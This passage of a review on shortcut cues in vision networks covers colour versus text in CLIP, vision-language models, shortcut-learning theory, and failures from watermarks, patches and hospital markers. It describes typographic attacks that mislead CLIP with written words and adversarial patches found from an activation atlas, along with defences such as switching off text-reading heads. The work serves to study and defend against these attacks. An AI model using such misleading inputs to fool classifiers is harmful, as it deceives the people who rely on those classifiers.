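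The main text and the appendix describe the method differently. The main text says that the averages came from all images with a given ink, whatever the word, while the appendix mentions only images whose word matches the ink. With matching images alone, the averages for red ink and for the word "red" would be identical. The edits for words and inks clearly differed, so the main text is probably right. The reported lengths also cannot refer to embeddings scaled to length 1, as the appendix describes, because the difference between two averages of such embeddings is never longer than 2.

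The embedding may contain the colour even when an edit fails. An average over ten different words includes much that is unrelated to the ink, and colour may be spread over entries that the selection removed. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates how far colour can be steered. CLIP can name plain colours, so some colour information does reach the embedding, but the steering results suggest that it is weaker, or harder to isolate, than information about words.

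### Models that answer in words

Teker and colleagues also showed the same 100 images to six vision-language models that answer in words, asking "What color is the word in this image?" Five answered as follows on the conflicting images:

- Kosmos-2 never reported the ink colour.
- InstructBLIP reported it for 28.9% of the images.
- BLIP-2 named both the word and the ink for 31.1%.
- GIT was divided between the two and gave neither for 18.9%.
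- LLaVA reported the ink for 54.4%, more often than the word.

The researchers point out that the question is ambiguous, because "the color" of the word "red" could mean the colour it names. They count only the ink colour as correct, so some errors may come from the other reading of the question.

LLaVA uses an image network from CLIP and names the ink colour in over half of the images, so this network must pass on enough information about the colour for LLaVA to do so. LLaVA receives the activations for individual patches, not only a summary of the whole image, and the colour may be easier to recover from those activations.

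For the sixth model, Qwen2-VL-7B, the researchers varied the wording. A long instruction to ignore the written word and name only the ink gave 31.1% correct answers on the conflicting images, while a shorter question about the ink gave 60.0%. They then tried nine wordings, most of which also asked for a single colour name in lower case. Some of the results were:

| Main part of the instruction | Ink colour given |
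|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97% |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image." | 88% |
| "name the color of the ink, not the written word" | 45% |
| "State the ink color of the letters." | 37% |
| "Ink color only" | 24% |

Qwen2-VL can therefore name the ink colour almost without error, and its failures under other wordings don't show that it fails to represent the colour. Clarity doesn't fully explain the differences between wordings, although Teker and colleagues suggest that specific and unambiguous instructions work best. The first and fourth instructions in the table ask for the same thing about equally clearly, but their results differ by 60 percentage points. Mentioning the written word may draw attention to it, as the researchers also suggest, but the two least successful instructions don't mention it, so a single wording is a poor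 basis for judging how strongly such a model prefers text to colour.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier and most are small by current standards, so their results do not show how the far more capable models of 2026 would answer. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of size or of training to follow instructions, because the models differ in both and in their image networks.

### Switching off the units that read text

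If text enters CLIP's answers through identifiable parts of the network, weakening those parts should protect it against typographic attacks. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) weakened such parts in five CLIP models that use vision transformers. Besides the image patches, these networks process a class token, an extra list of numbers that collects information from the patches through attention heads and becomes the image's embedding. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each computes its own proportions for combining the patches.

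Hufe and colleagues put a misleading class name at a random place in photographs from 100 ImageNet classes to find where the class token receives written words. They trained two linear probes on the class token in each layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written name. Accuracy for the object rose gradually across the layers. Accuracy for the written name was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and was above 99% at the end.

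They then looked for the heads responsible. They placed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the patches went to those with text:

text share = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

If a head spread its attention evenly over the image, the share falling on the text would equal the fraction of the image that the text covers. In the smallest model, a few heads in the second half of the network had a much larger share on the text than the other heads. The most selective one also became active for incidental text in ordinary photographs, such as watermarks.

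Their defence, Dyslexify, starts with the heads that have the largest text share. For each head, it sets the contribution to the class token to zero and checks the accuracy on attacked and ordinary photographs. It leaves a head on if switching it off does not help against attacks, and it stops before accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by one percentage point. This method switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads, without any retraining. In a separate experiment, the researchers made the selected heads draw less on the patches and more on the class token itself. This made the attacks less effective, which is evidence that these heads transmit the text.

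The table shows accuracy before and after the defence, with the models ordered from smallest to largest. The last column shows accuracy on a test of reading words in photographs, with a short list of possible answers for each.

| Model | Attacked photographs | Ordinary photographs | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
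| ViT-H | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

The defence recovers most of the accuracy lost to the attacks and barely lowers accuracy on these ordinary photographs. ViT-L lost somewhat more in two other tests, 1.2 points for dishes of food and 1.7 points for types of aircraft. The largest loss is in reading, where accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points depending on the model and the length of the answer list. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend these models only where misleading text is a greater danger than losing the ability to read.

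The defence also raised ViT-L's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0% on a set of 1,000 pictures of real attacks written on sticky notes. An earlier method, Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned element to CLIP's text input, reached only 62.2%. But on a smaller set of 180 pictures, Defense-Prefix reached 82.8% and the newer defence 60.6%. Other defences retrain the network, transform its embeddings or use sparse autoencoders.

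When Hufe and colleagues blurred every region that a text detector found in the attacked ImageNet photographs, all five models were more accurate than with Dyslexify. ViT-G, for instance, reached 79.6% instead of 68.8%. On ordinary photographs, blurring changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. Blurring requires an extra step for every image, whereas the heads have to be switched off only once.

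Misleading text can reduce a model's accuracy even in a field where colour is informative. Hufe and colleagues tested a version of CLIP adapted to images of skin lesions, for which other classifiers rely heavily on colour. On one set of melanoma images, misleading text reduced the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the selected heads raised it to 81.4%.

Dyslexify may not protect models that answer in words. It removes text from the class token only, and models such as LLaVA also use the patches, where the text remains. Hufe and colleagues tested how well CLIP recognises objects and lesions but not ink colours, so it is unknown whether a CLIP model without its text-reading heads would pass the Stroop test.

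## Why training favours some cues over colour

The training loss has no term for any particular cue. If ImageNet classifiers rely more on contours than on colour, and CLIP responds to a written word rather than the colour of its ink, the reasons must lie in the training data, the architecture or the training procedure. Researchers have proposed four explanations. Colour may predict the class less reliably than other cues do, or other cues may be easier for a network to extract. Random colour changes during training may teach a network to ignore colour. Training on captions that repeat the words in an image may teach a network to read.

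### How reliably colour predicts the class

Colour is a poor guide to classes such as cars and shirts, whose members come in many colours. Nearly all cars, however, have wheels below their windows. *REFRESH*, a paper about how people weigh different properties of objects, describes a study that asked adults about the first 300 nouns children learn. Judging by their answers, nouns for solid objects usually cover things of similar shape, while nouns for substances cover things of the same material. Crayons share a shape and a material but vary widely in colour.

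Colour also changes with the light. *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception* describes an analysis of 622 daylight measurements from the UK, the US and Canada, in which the colour of the light varied mainly between yellow and blue. Daylight can therefore make a white shirt look yellowish or bluish in a photograph, but seldom green or pink. Lamps and camera settings add further variation.

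Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, define a cue's predictivity, ρ, as the probability that the cue alone indicates the right class. Suppose there are two classes, and a cue has an average value of +μ in one and −μ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Then

ρ = ½ [1 + erf(μ/√2)]

where erf is the error function, a standard function for normal distributions. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and a μ of 0.25 gives 0.60. More variation within the classes lowers μ, because μ measures the distance between them in standard deviations.

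Colour is much more useful for recognising some ImageNet classes than others. *Multiple Hypothesis Colorization* (2016), about adding colour to grey photographs, describes an image's colours as strongly correlated with its category. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) tested a VGG network on 48,000 ImageNet photographs, both in grey and with colours that a program had predicted from the grey versions. Recolouring made the most difference for categories with a diagnostic colour, such as birds and fruit. The program had no access to the original colours, so any gain must have come from adding typical ones.

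*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports the effect of swapping two colour channels in photographs that a network had classified correctly. Of 35 oranges, the network still recognised one after a swap of green and blue, and none after a swap of red and green. Of 48 goldfinches, it recognised none after the green and blue swap, and three after the red and green swap. The most affected classes also included pizza, meat loaf and several breeds of dog, such as the Rottweiler. Many breeds have similar outlines, so coat colour can distinguish them.

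Burgert and colleagues found unusually heavy reliance on colour for different classes, such as sunglasses and gongs. They turned the photographs grey, which only removes the colour cue, whereas swapping colour channels can give an orange the colour of something else.

Averages over broad categories hide such differences. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), three networks lost 4.81% of accuracy on grey photographs from 16 categories, while people lost 1.88%, which was not a significant drop. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) reports very small losses for 76 networks. Excluding 12 others, including AlexNet, that scored below 50% on low-contrast grey images probably made these losses look smaller. Rafegas and colleagues measured a much larger loss for VGG-M and reject the common belief that colour is dispensable.

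All these tests used networks trained on colour photographs. Researchers can also measure how much colour adds to the other cues by training a network without it. *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) reports such a test for face recognition. A network trained only on grey photographs matched colour photographs of faces about as accurately as one trained in colour. The researchers point out that a person's colours vary across photographs from the web. For this task, then, colour adds almost nothing that a network cannot learn from other cues, but the same isn't true of telling oranges from lemons.

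If training favours predictive cues, the same architecture should become more sensitive to colour when colour is more useful in its training data. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) reports that the average colour selectivity of a ResNet's units depends on the training dataset. The greater reliance on colour in medical models also fits this explanation, though medical photographs differ from everyday ones in many other ways.

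### When one cue is easier to extract

Two cues can predict the label equally well and still have unequal effects on a network. Take a label y that is either +1 or −1, a shape input of 2y and a colour input of y. Each input identifies the class perfectly, but the shape signal is twice as strong. The network's score is

s = w₁(2y) + w₂(y)

and training minimises ½(y − s)². With a step size of η, each step adds η(y − s) times the input to each weight. Both weights start at zero, so s is zero too, and the first step gives

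w₁ = ηy(2y) = 2η

w₂ = ηy(y) = η

because y² = 1. The weights are in the ratio 2:1. The shape input is also twice as large, so shape contributes 4ηy to the score and colour only ηy, a ratio of 4:1.

Later steps keep this ratio because every example changes the weights in the same direction. Training ends at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.2, where shape contributes 0.8y and colour 0.2y. If the two cues then conflict, the network always follows shape, although colour alone would still give the right answer every time.

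The advantage can disappear when the cues are noisy. If shape and colour are equally reliable and their errors are independent, a linear model that reaches the lowest penalty gives the doubled shape input half the weight it gives colour. The two cues then contribute equally, and the stronger signal only makes shape faster to learn.

Hermann and colleagues tested how a cue's predictivity interacts with its availability, their term for how easily a network can extract the cue. They generated artificial data with two cues, one of which had a predictivity of 0.9. The other was equally or less predictive, but they multiplied its signal, sometimes by a factor of 64 or more. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data.

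When both cues were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased towards the amplified cue. Networks without non-linear steps were relatively unbiased, which fits the argument about noisy cues, but a single layer that set negative values to zero was enough to produce a bias.

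Hermann and colleagues also analysed this mathematically with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for very wide networks. If aᵢ is the amplification of cue i and μᵢ is its average value as defined above, a two-layer network with this non-linear step is more sensitive to the first cue when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Training would favour a cue with a predictivity of 0.85 (μ = 1.04) over one with 0.90 (μ = 1.28) if the first cue's signal were more than about 1.24 times as strong. This threshold is approximate because the derivation assumes very little noise and replaces part of the kernel with a simpler function.

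They prove that linear networks have no such bias. This is consistent with the 4:1 ratio because their measure tracks whether strengthening a cue changes the pattern of a network's predictions, apart from their overall size. In this approximation a linear network has only one possible pattern, a₁μ₁x₁ + a₂μ₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, so the measure is always zero. For a₁ = 2, a₂ = 1 and equal μ, this formula gives contributions of 4:1.

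In images, a cue can be more available simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger object, even when its colour was less predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a set of pictures where the background usually, but not always, fits the type of bird. Removing the background's colour made the network better at classifying birds on the wrong background, so colour had been part of the shortcut.

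Outside artificial data, predictivity and availability are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises as its correlation with the true label increases. The measure can also miss a shortcut if the network learns another one first.

### Colour often wins in artificial images

Colour is easy to extract from untrained networks, so low availability doesn't explain why networks rely on it less. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 100,000 images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours and ran them through AlexNet and ResNet50 before any training. A simple classifier fitted to the untrained networks' activations identified colour best, then shape, then texture, and it identified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

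They then trained the networks on images in which shape and colour both predicted the label. Afterwards, colour could be read almost perfectly from AlexNet's activations, while shape was harder to read from some layers than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the networks represented shape better.

These results concern what the networks represented. Hermann and Lampinen also measured which cues a network relied on, in another experiment that used lists of zeros and ones instead of images. The network relied more on an easy cue with a predictivity of 0.8 than on a difficult one with a predictivity of 0.9. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) continues this work with simpler shapes and textures.

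In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks on images of small objects on a black background, in which colour, shape, size and orientation predicted three labels equally well. They then tested the networks on images in which the cues disagreed. A simple feed-forward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer all followed colour almost every time. The feed-forward network's and the transformer's answers matched the other cues no more often than chance. When the researchers left colour out, the networks mostly used size.

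Scimeca and colleagues explain this by the length of the shortest description of each cue. A program can read the colour of a plain object from one pixel, but it must compare many pixels to identify the object's shape. They argue that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. This account fits their ranking of the cues, but it is less direct evidence than the experiment.

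Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, found no strong preference among colour, shape and texture. They made ten features (four coloured circles, three shapes and three textures) and trained ResNet-18 on classes that each contained two of them. In the test images, they paired features from different classes and recorded which one determined the network's answer. The features covering the most pixels determined the answer most often. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the order of preference.

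The different designs may explain why models favoured colour in one set of experiments and not in the other. Hermann and Lampinen, like Scimeca and colleagues, applied colour and shape to the same object, so every pixel of it showed its colour. Wolff and Wolff put the cues on separate objects and compared objects of similar size. Equal pixel counts don't guarantee equal information, however, because a shape may be defined mainly by its edge. Wolff and Wolff's result shows that models don't favour any one type of cue under all conditions, but it doesn't show that the three types are equally easy to extract.

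Wolff and Wolff also varied the hue of the blue circle while keeping its size fixed. The more the hue varied, the less often the network followed it. The network's preference for colour also fell as they made the blue more like green, or when they left the circle out of some training images. In these controlled tests of the first explanation, the same network relied less on a colour when that colour became a less consistent guide to the class. The tests used only simple figures, but they support the idea that variation within classes reduces the use of colour in ImageNet.

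Availability better explains the texture answers in the cue-conflict experiment, where texture covered the background as well as the object. When Wolff and Wolff made the background white, ResNet50's share of shape answers rose from 21.4% to 66.3%, while the proportion of images it classified by either cue hardly changed. Also halving the object's size raised the share to 87.7%, although the network then matched fewer images to either cue. Much of the apparent preference for texture therefore came from the amount of texture in the images.

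### Random colour changes during training

Training programs often alter photographs at random, a practice called augmentation. If the same banana appears in yellow, blue and grey with the same label, colour becomes a poor guide to the class, even when the original photographs have consistent colours.

The best-known case is SimCLR, a method for training without labels. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, make two altered copies of every photograph in a batch and train the network to match them. For copies i and j of the same photograph, the penalty is

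−log [exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ)]

where s is the cosine similarity of the network's outputs, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over every copy k except i itself. The penalty is small when the output for i is close to the output for j and far from all the others.

If the copies are just different crops, they usually have similar colours. A network could then match them using only their colour histograms, which count how many pixels have each colour value, without learning to recognise any object. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with crops from two photographs, and conjecture that networks exploit the shortcut.

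Their remedy is to change brightness, contrast, saturation and hue at random and sometimes remove colour altogether. They tested several strengths of this distortion on ResNet50, trained either with SimCLR or with labels. For SimCLR, they fitted a linear classifier to the finished network. The ImageNet accuracies were:

| Strength of colour distortion | SimCLR | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
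| 1/8 | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| 1/4 | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| 1/2 | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 75.7% |

Stronger colour distortion helped SimCLR and slightly harmed training with labels. This fits the conjecture, since a histogram can identify a photograph but rarely an ImageNet class. Chen and colleagues also found that networks trained with only one kind of alteration could match the copies almost perfectly, yet represented the images poorly. But stronger distortion also makes matching harder in general, which could account for part of the gain. A more direct test would compare how much accuracy networks trained with and without distortion lose on grey photographs.

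A network trained with SimCLR's distortion still keeps some information about colour. A small classifier could tell colour images from grey ones 97.4% of the time using the network's final output, and 99.3% of the time using the layer that researchers normally use after training. Guessing would be right 80% of the time. This distinction is easy, though, and a network could make it without representing particular hues.

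CLIP was trained without random colour changes, yet it lost little accuracy on grey photographs in tests by Burgert and colleagues. This suggests that colour augmentation is not the main reason networks rely little on colour. It may still explain the insensitivity to hue that Fel and colleagues suspected in a vision transformer, but they did not check by retraining the network without it.

### Captions that repeat the text in the image

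CLIP's training uses a penalty similar to SimCLR's, but it matches images with captions instead of other crops. If a poster's caption contains the poster's title, a network can match the two by reading the title. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often this is possible in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. They used a program to detect and read the text in each image.

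The program found text in 54.6% of the images. In about 61% of those, the caption contained at least one of the words exactly as the program read it. The paper's introduction gives this figure as over 90%, which doesn't match its own counts. Across the whole collection, 15.4% of the words in captions also appeared in the image, or 30.5% when the researchers allowed for small spelling differences.

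Filtering with CLIP may have caused part of this overlap. LAION-2B includes only pairs whose image and caption had a similarity above 0.28 according to OpenAI's CLIP. When Lin and colleagues erased the detected text from images, the average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they instead erased areas where other images had text, it fell only to 0.326. The filter therefore favoured images whose captions repeat their text. In CC12M, a smaller collection that was not filtered with CLIP, only 6.2% of caption words exactly matched text in the image.

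To test the effect on training, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on different selections of three million pairs from LAION-2B. The table shows their ImageNet accuracy without any further training:

| Training pairs | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| No text in the images | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| Text in every image | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Text in every image, no caption words repeated | 19.3% | 13.2% |
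| Text in every image, at least 30% of caption words repeated | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Text in every image, all caption words repeated | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The models became much worse at recognising objects when the captions repeated text in the images, as one would expect if reading had replaced other ways of matching images to captions. Text that the captions did not repeat did little harm. Models trained only on images with text were also better at matching pictures of words to the words themselves than models trained on a random selection of images or on images without text.

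This is stronger evidence than the overlap alone, because the researchers changed the training data and kept the training procedure the same. But the selections also differed in subject. Posters, book covers and advertisements probably have more repeated text than holiday photographs, and a model may learn less about ImageNet's classes from them. Raising the share of repeated words did not steadily improve reading, perhaps because captions with more repetition were shorter. A cleaner test would keep the images and rewrite only the captions.

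Learning to read also has benefits. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, on similar selections. After training on images with text, it correctly answered 19.1% of questions about text in photographs, compared with 13.7% after training on images without text. Its accuracy on general questions was lower after training on images with text, at 68.9% compared with 71.2%.

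They also trained a larger CLIP model on 107 million image-caption pairs with no text detected in the images. For this model, the average similarity between a picture of a word and the word itself was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, but OpenAI had used almost four times as many pairs.

None of these experiments measured the use of colour. Training on captions that repeat the text in images can explain why CLIP reads, but it need not weaken CLIP's use of colour, especially as captions sometimes mention colours. If reading suppresses the use of colour, the model trained on images without text should name the ink colour more often than OpenAI's CLIP when a colour word is printed in a conflicting colour. Lin and colleagues have released the model, so other researchers could test this.

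## Failures on adversarial and unusual images

A network can make mistakes when a cue it has learned to use appears in an image of something else, changes or disappears. If feature visualisation shows which cues a network uses, it should help researchers predict these mistakes. It has done so in a few cases, but researchers found most of the known failures in other ways.

### Patches predicted from an atlas

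The clearest successful prediction is the baseball that turns a grey whale into a great white shark. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* explains how Carter and colleagues arrived at it. For each pattern of activations h in a layer of InceptionV1, they estimated how much it supports a class k:

support(k) = h · ∇s(k)

where ∇s(k) is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. To compare two classes, they placed each pattern further left or right according to the difference between its support for one class and for the other. They then generated a picture for each pattern and looked for pictures that seemed out of place.

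When "snorkel" was compared with "scuba diver", a round, shiny, metallic object appeared on the diver's side. This object also strongly supported "steam locomotive", so the network was probably using its locomotive features to recognise air tanks. When the whale was compared with the shark, the picture that suggested the baseball supported several kinds of ball, "baseball" most strongly.

A larger baseball changed the network's answer again, from "great white shark" to "baseball". A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each unit of the ball's size adds 4 points to the shark and 8 to the baseball:

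| Size of the ball | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 21 | 24 |

The shark needs only a little extra support to overtake the whale, while the baseball starts far behind but gains faster.

Noodles were more typical of "wok" than of "frying pan", but their picture was closer to the middle of the comparison. As expected from that position, pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan had a weaker effect than the baseball did.

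The overall success rate of about two in five is a better measure of such predictions than the rate of about half with the best corner and size, because choosing the best of several attempts raises any patch's success rate. For example, with four independent attempts per photograph, a patch that worked in 10% of attempts would succeed in 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of photographs. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the rates might differ for new ones. Carter and colleagues compared each object with a patch of random noise to check that the object did more than cover the whale. They note that patches designed by an optimisation program work much more reliably than theirs.

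### A source tag on photographs of horses

Writing in an image can mislead a classifier even if the classifier can't read. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an example in PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs for comparing classifiers. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag near the bottom, often on the left. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a program had gathered the collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where pictures of horses often carried a copyright mark.

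Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a CNN with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises local edge patterns in a greyscale version of the image. The two models had almost the same average precision for horses, 81.6% for the CNN and 80.5% for the older model, so the test results gave no sign of a problem.

The researchers discovered it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which produces a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to a score. The method starts from the score and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs. In the simplest version, if two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 6, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same at every step:

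Σ R(p) = f(x)

where R(p) is the relevance of pixel p and f(x) is the score. Unlike a feature visualisation, a heatmap explains the answer for one existing photograph. The CNN's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the tag.

When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the model classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the CNN. These examples show that the tag can determine the classification, but not how much accuracy would fall across the collection. Only about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag, so removing all the tags could directly affect at most that share.

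The older model probably learned this shortcut because it represents several areas of the image separately. A tag that is always in the same corner therefore gets its own weights. Colour can't have contributed, since the model processes only grey images.

Inspecting thousands of heatmaps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones. It sorted the older model's heatmaps for horse photographs into four groups. One focused on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other surroundings, one on tags in upright photographs, and one on tags in wide photographs.

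The same analysis exposed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected the CNN's heatmaps themselves. A program had made photographs square by repeating the pixels at their edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced strips of plain blue sky, which the CNN used as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing how the program filled the strips strongly affected the CNN's output. Recolouring them would help show whether their blue colour or their smoothness mattered.

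### A watermark that suggests cartons

ImageNet contains a similar shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, naming a carton factory or a contact person. Heatmaps showed that ResNet50 focused on the watermark. The carton photographs in the validation set have no watermark, and the network recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of photographs overall.

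Li and colleagues then added a transparent watermark to every validation photograph. The watermark repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut", which is unrelated to cartons.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Change with watermark | Change for cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ResNet50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 60.1% | −17.3 points | +52 points |
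| ViT-L/16 trained on labels | 79.6% | −6.2 points | +34 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.5% | −4.4 points | +12 points |
| Average of all models tested | 78.6% | −10.7 points | +26.7 points |

The watermark made cartons easier to recognise and other things harder, as one would expect if the networks associate it with cartons. But this association may not explain most of the lost accuracy. ResNet50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, while its accuracy fell by 26.7 points, so many of the new errors were probably answers other than "carton". The watermark also covers part of the object, which could reduce accuracy even without the association.

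In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested 20 ImageNet networks and found that other classes are also sensitive to Chinese characters. They added random strings of seven characters to 998 photographs and measured how well each class score distinguished the marked photographs from the originals. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked photograph has a higher score than a randomly chosen original. A value of 0.5 means the score gives no information about the mark.

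Chinese characters strongly affected the scores for "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), up to 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to them. Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals had weaker effects, mostly on classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable cue. A high AUC means that the mark changes a score by more than the score usually varies between photographs. This does not necessarily cause a misclassification, because the class may still be far from the top answer.

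Carter and colleagues did not find the link between Chinese characters and cartons or brooms from the text region in InceptionV1's activation atlas. A link between one script and an unrelated class can be easy to miss in an atlas, because each picture averages many patterns and the support labels name only the classes that a pattern favours most.

Bykov and colleagues also tested a simple remedy for people who reuse a trained network on new classes. In the layer before the class scores, they ignored the units that responded most to the watermark, then trained a new last layer on the rest. In DenseNet-161, a CNN, leaving out 0.5% of the layer's units greatly reduced the new classes' sensitivity to the watermark, and leaving out up to 10% did not significantly reduce accuracy.

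### When correcting one shortcut strengthens another

Removing one shortcut doesn't guarantee that a network will use the intended cue. Li and colleagues tested this with UrbanCars, a set of artificial images in which a network has to tell urban cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time.

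A ResNet50 classified 97.6% of test images correctly when they had the same regularities as the training images. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was misleading, and by 11.2 when only the second object was. When both were misleading, it fell by 69.2 points, far more than the sum of the separate losses. Testing one cue at a time can therefore greatly understate how much a network depends on several cues together.

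The researchers then applied a training method that gives more weight to the groups of images on which a network does worst. When the method had labels only for the background, the accuracy drop from a misleading background shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the drop from a misleading second object grew from 11.3 to 26.9. Both drops shrank when the method had labels for the background and the second object. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that researchers lacked a theory of when correcting one shortcut strengthens another.

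### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Medical images can reveal where they were taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images.

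A network trained on both collections reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources. Here, the AUC is the probability that an image with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. On images from Indiana University, it fell to 0.815. The network could have gained much of its advantage on the first test by recognising the hospital. About 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If a model ranked images only by hospital and counted ties as half, its AUC would be about

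0.92 × 0.80 + ½ (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) = 0.86

Zech and colleagues calculated that a model ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate would reach an AUC of 0.861 on the test images. They also trained a network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its heatmaps often highlighted the corners and the metal markers that technicians use to label the patient's left or right side. Other parts of the image also revealed the source. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

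To test whether a network uses such clues to predict pneumonia, the researchers kept the total number of cases constant and changed how the cases were divided between the two sources:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

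The more informative the hospital was, the better the networks did on the familiar sources and the worse they did on the Indiana images. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. It doesn't show how much they used the metal markers, because Zech and colleagues did not remove or move them. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

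A network could also tell whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The researchers inspected the images and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so this difference in brightness could also serve as a shortcut.

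A more direct test would be to move a marker from one class to another. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes such a test with artificial symbols on chest X-rays, one for each of five labels. In training, 81% of the images had the symbols for the correct labels and 9% had symbols for the wrong labels. In one version of the test, each symbol appeared only on images without the matching label. A network that relies too much on the symbols should have very low accuracy on this version. Li and colleagues also cite models for diagnosing COVID-19 that became significantly worse when cues such as hospital tags were removed.

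Feature visualisation revealed none of these uses of text and markers. Heatmaps exposed the source tag and helped to explain the watermark and the hospital clues. Heatmaps work well for such shortcuts because a tag in a corner is easy to recognise once someone knows where to look. They would be less helpful if the misleading cue were the colour of the whole image.

### Unusual colours

Classifiers usually lose only a little accuracy on everyday photographs when colour is removed. The loss can be much larger for objects with a characteristic colour. For example, one network almost never recognised oranges after the green channel was swapped with red or blue.

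Swapping channels changes brightness as well as hue, so weaker outlines might have contributed to these errors. A standard formula estimates brightness as

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

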